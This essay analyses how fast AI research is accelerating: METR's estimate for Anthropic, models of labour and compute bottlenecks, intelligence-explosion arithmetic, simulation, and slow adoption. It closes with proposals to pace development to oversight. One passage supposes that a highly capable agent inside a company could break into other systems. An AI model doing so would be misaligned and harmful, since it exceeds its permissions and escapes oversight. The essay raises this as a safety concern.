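AI research is much more like writing software than developing drugs. A researcher writes the code for a new training method, trains a model and checks its scores, all on computers, without having to wait for patients to recover as drug developers do. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as reducing the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, through better algorithms or data.

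METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct public evidence of how fast this work now goes. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimate that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

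The evaluators think that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, and are confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models did not cause it. They are much less certain about the size of the speed-up. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and performance on these may be a poor guide to performance on messier work. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

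Even with these doubts, the estimate is strong evidence that AI research is no longer held to its old pace. It is weaker evidence about the future pace, which depends on how much of the research still has to wait for computers.

### Researchers speed up more than research

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become to double the company's overall progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

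Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half of earlier progress, and training compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If algorithms contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the speed-up in algorithms between 2.5 and three times, then widens the range to between two and three because AI may not be responsible for all of it.

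Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour when computing power stays the same. Making discoveries two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labour. Researchers need still more labour to keep that pace as they use up the easier ideas, so Cotra suggests that AI may now be making researchers about ten times faster, and Anthropic's staff have informally estimated twelve times.

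On these estimates, model development speeds up much less than labour does, but that doesn't show that progress is close to a ceiling. Suppose making researchers ten times faster has made discovery three times faster. By Amdahl's law, about 26% of the original time must then have been waiting that AI can't shorten, and discovery could never become more than 3.9 times faster. Cotra's square-root rule fits the same figures almost as well but has no ceiling.

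| How much faster AI makes researchers | Speed-up in discovery if 26% of the work must wait | Speed-up by the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.75 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 3.85 | 32 |

Under Amdahl's law, extra labour can't make up for time spent waiting for an experiment, but under the square-root rule it can help, because researchers with more time can choose better experiments, design smaller ones and learn more from each result. Both are probably true to some degree. We can't tell from today's figures which is closer to the truth, because the two columns barely differ until AI makes researchers much faster.

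Similar reasoning applies to code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In a scenario considered by the researcher Thomas Kwa, engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding. If every piece of code still needed as much of that other work as before, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise means that the other work has become faster too, or that much of the new code needs less of it. If engineers are using the extra code to try more weak ideas, counting code will greatly overstate progress.

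The best evidence about bottlenecks isn't public. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers can give the finding some weight because of who made it, but they can't check whether the limits are weak or just a little further off.

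### Computing power as the remaining brake

Anthropic's recent models suggest that computing power limits AI progress less than many people had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a disclosure by the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases far fewer. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more.

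A training run of 10²⁶ operations still takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips that each carry out 400 trillion useful operations a second. Better algorithms can shorten this wait, unlike the wait for a drug trial. An algorithm that needs half as many operations would produce an equally good model in 14 or 15 days. Developers could instead keep the run at 29 days and get a better model.

Researchers also need chips for the many experiments that come before the main run. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster researchers just put more pressure on the supply of chips, power and clean data. Kaplan likewise regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Algorithms have contributed more to recent progress, but researchers need computing power to discover them.

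If so, some of the speed-up may have come from buying more of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, making labour four times as productive makes progress 2.1 times as fast. If the company also gives its researchers four times as much computing power, progress becomes four times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more computing power for its researchers as AI made them faster, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this is included. This doesn't contradict the evaluators' finding about training compute, which is separate from the computing power used for research.

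The only evidence for the purchase is the company's incentives, so data on Anthropic's actual spending on research computing could disprove the argument. If Tadepalli is right, progress would slow when the company could no longer increase that spending, and governments could deliberately slow progress by limiting computing power for research.

Chip-making is the slowest part of this chain and the most like Silver and Sutton's drug trial, because factories take years to build and software can't speed up physical steps such as concrete setting. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model what would happen if growth in computing power slowed. They measure ability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, meaning how long those tasks take a person. In their model, spending on computing power also drives better algorithms, so the growth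 rate of ability is proportional to the growth rate of computing power. For example, if task length doubles every six months when computing power quadruples every year, it would take a year to double if computing power only doubled every year.

That would be a substantial slowdown, but the model is built on the assumption that software can't keep accelerating by itself, and whether it can is the main dispute about self-improvement.

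### Whether software could accelerate by itself

In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI would improve its own software, the better software would do research faster, and progress would accelerate without more chips. The research group Forethought has studied whether this could happen. That depends on whether AI's research speed grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third 6.75, and so on. In theory, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

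Unavoidable waiting slows growth in the first case. If six of the 12 months in the first doubling are a training run that nobody can shorten, the next doublings take 10.5 and about 9.4 months, and later ones approach six months but never go below it. The wait prevents the explosion, but ability can still eventually nearly quadruple every year. If better algorithms also shorten the training run, doublings could take less than six months.

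Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines one reason past progress may exaggerate what better software can achieve without more chips. Some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Part of the apparent progress in software therefore depends on larger runs, and would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing.

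Davidson accepts that this makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data that would test the guess.

In "Foom & Doom", a pair of posts from 2025, Byrnes argues that a new kind of AI that learns more as a brain does could go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further research, perhaps no more than 30 person-years. This wouldn't require a loop of self-improvement, so slowing each cycle wouldn't help much. His main evidence is the human brain, which shows that a powerful general learner can run on little energy and learn from one lifetime of experience. That leaves open how close researchers are to building one, and whether turning a weak version into a strong one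 would take only a little more research.

His scenario is especially relevant to Silver and Sutton because they want to build that sort of learner. The current evidence of acceleration comes from language models, so a slowdown there would be weak evidence of how quickly a different kind of agent would improve.

### Ways round the delay

Real-world time seems to slow self-improvement more for experiential agents than for language models. To find out whether a new design learns better from a year of ordinary life, researchers might have to run it for a year. If a business agent learned only from its annual profit, 20 rounds of learning would take 20 years. But developers can shorten such waits in several ways.

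Many copies of an AI agent can run at once. Ten thousand fitness assistants that pool their observations gather about 27 years of experience every day, so they can detect small effects that one assistant would miss. But pooling doesn't make delayed effects appear any sooner. If a running plan damages knees after a year, no amount of data from the first month will include the injury.

Copies can also save time when an agent is searching for something. Suppose a laboratory wants the lowest dose of a compound that kills a bacterium. There are a million possible doses, every dose above the right one also works, and each test takes a day. Running one test at a time, the laboratory can halve the range each day and find the dose in 20 days. An automated laboratory that runs 999 tests at once can divide the range into a thousand parts on the first day, then divide the right part into a thousand again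 on the second. It finishes in a tenth of the time but uses about 100 times as many tests. Even with more tests at once, it couldn't finish in less than a day, because the bacteria need that long to grow.

An agent can also learn before the final result arrives. If a user's resting heart rate improves in the first week, a fitness assistant's value function can raise its estimate of the year's result, and the assistant can adjust its advice at once. Silver and Sutton want better methods for learning from such unfinished sequences. The business agent could learn from each week's orders instead of waiting for the annual accounts. This works only if the early signs predict the later result, and an agent can learn which signs do so only from finished cases or from people who already know.

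Real-world time also slows self-improvement less as agents learn more from each experience. If one agent needs 1,000 attempts to learn a physical task and a better one needs ten, the better one takes a hundredth as long. Sutton's company is trying to build agents that learn more efficiently from the real world, so its success would reduce this delay.

### The dispute over simulation

Simulation could remove most of the waiting. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real time simulates a year in under nine hours, and developers can run many simulators at once. Silver's company plans to train its agents this way.

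Sutton and Javed think the world is too complex for any simulator, and they also call synthetic data (data generated by computers rather than recorded from the world) "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital. So the two people who made the third claim now disagree about whether agents need real experience to become highly capable, and the claim depends on that point.

The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Sutton published an early method, Dyna, in which an agent learns its own model of the world and practises inside it. In their paper, he and Silver recommend such models, which the agent keeps correcting as real results come in. A fitness assistant could use one to predict how a hard workout would affect a user's sleep before suggesting it.

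Small errors limit how far ahead such a model can predict. Suppose it has a 99% chance of getting each day right, errors are independent, and one error makes the rest of the prediction wrong. It then has a 74% chance of predicting a month correctly and less than a 3% chance of predicting a year. This is a harsh test, because many predictions don't need every day to be right, but it shows why practice in a model can replace real experience for short tasks much sooner than for long ones.

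How much simulation helps also depends on how well people understand what they are simulating. A robot can learn to balance in simulation because engineers know the physics well enough. Nobody can simulate a whole patient well enough to replace a drug trial, because the trial is partly meant to discover facts about the body that nobody knows.

When an agent trains a model to test a new algorithm, the computer runs the real experiment, not a simulation of one. AI research, the activity that most directly affects AI's own progress, is therefore among the least exposed to the delay Silver and Sutton describe.

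Competition further weakens the limit that real-world time puts on self-improvement, because a slow method holds back the whole field only if no faster method is good enough. If Sutton's agents take a year to show an improvement and Silver's take a night, companies in a hurry will prefer Silver's, unless real experience produces clearly better agents.

### Ability and use

The best argument for real-world limits is about how AI spreads. In the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and getting people to adopt them, and they expect the later stages to take decades. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to reorganise the buildings and the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving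 cars, companies also have to expand slowly and gather real-world experience as they go.

These limits are plausible for hospitals, courts and power stations. The evidence about Anthropic doesn't contradict them, because it covers how quickly models improve at well-specified tasks, not how quickly institutions change. A model could become twice as good at medical questions in a year while hospitals kept using the same software.

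Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the need for real-world experience will slow AI's gains in ability. Their argument is strongest for skills that people learn mainly by practising on the job, such as managing staff or negotiating. It is much weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer immediately. AI research requires both kinds of skill. A computer can check most of the work of writing an experiment's code, but deciding which experiments are worth months of computing time is closer to a skill learned on the job.

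Slow growth in agents' abilities and slow adoption protect against different harms. Slow adoption gives society time to adjust to job losses and to notice faulty products. It offers less protection against an agent that has become very capable inside one company's computers, since the agent could break into other systems even if no hospital had adopted it. If ability grows quickly while use grows slowly, the newest agents may also become dangerous before people have much experience of what they do.

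### Slow learning and late correction

The delay that slows an agent's improvement can also slow the discovery of harm, so more people are hurt before it is fixed. Silver and Sutton's first two benefits depend on feedback quick enough for the agent or its users to correct a mistake early, while the third depends on slow feedback. If the results of a running plan take a year to appear, the assistant has to wait a year to learn that the plan works, and its user has to wait as long to learn that it damages knees.

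A slower pace would still help if it gave people more time between generations of agents. The important measure is how far an agent can change before its developers learn what an earlier version did. Suppose an assistant updates its policy every day using data on steps and sleep, but injuries take a year to show. The assistant will have changed 365 times before anyone sees the first injury. If every process took ten times as long, the assistant would update every ten days and injuries would show after ten years, so it would still have changed 365 times by then.

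For safety, agents should improve more slowly than people discover the harm they cause. At present the reverse tends to happen, because an agent can gain ability in hours from tests on a computer, while harm to a person's health, judgement or relationships appears more slowly. Simulation would widen this gap, because it speeds up training but not the discovery of anything the simulator leaves out.

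Developers can narrow the gap between an agent's gain in ability and the discovery of its harms by delaying new versions. A company could hold back the next version of a fitness assistant until it had six months of injury records from users of the last one. This would give up much of the continual adaptation that Silver and Sutton want, but the company could still make urgent corrections. The rule would slow the gain in ability without also slowing the discovery of harm, as the natural delay in real-world feedback does.

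Leading developers have begun to discuss deliberate limits of this kind. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. As Kaplan describes the proposal, a company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

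These proposals suggest that people running the leading laboratories don't expect physical delays to slow AI enough. Pachocki's proposal would tie gains in ability to gains in oversight, which the delay of a drug trial doesn't do. But pretraining loss would be a poor measure of an experiential agent's ability. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which such agents would gain most of their ability. An agent that learned with no human data, like the one Silver's company plans, would have no pretraining loss to measure.
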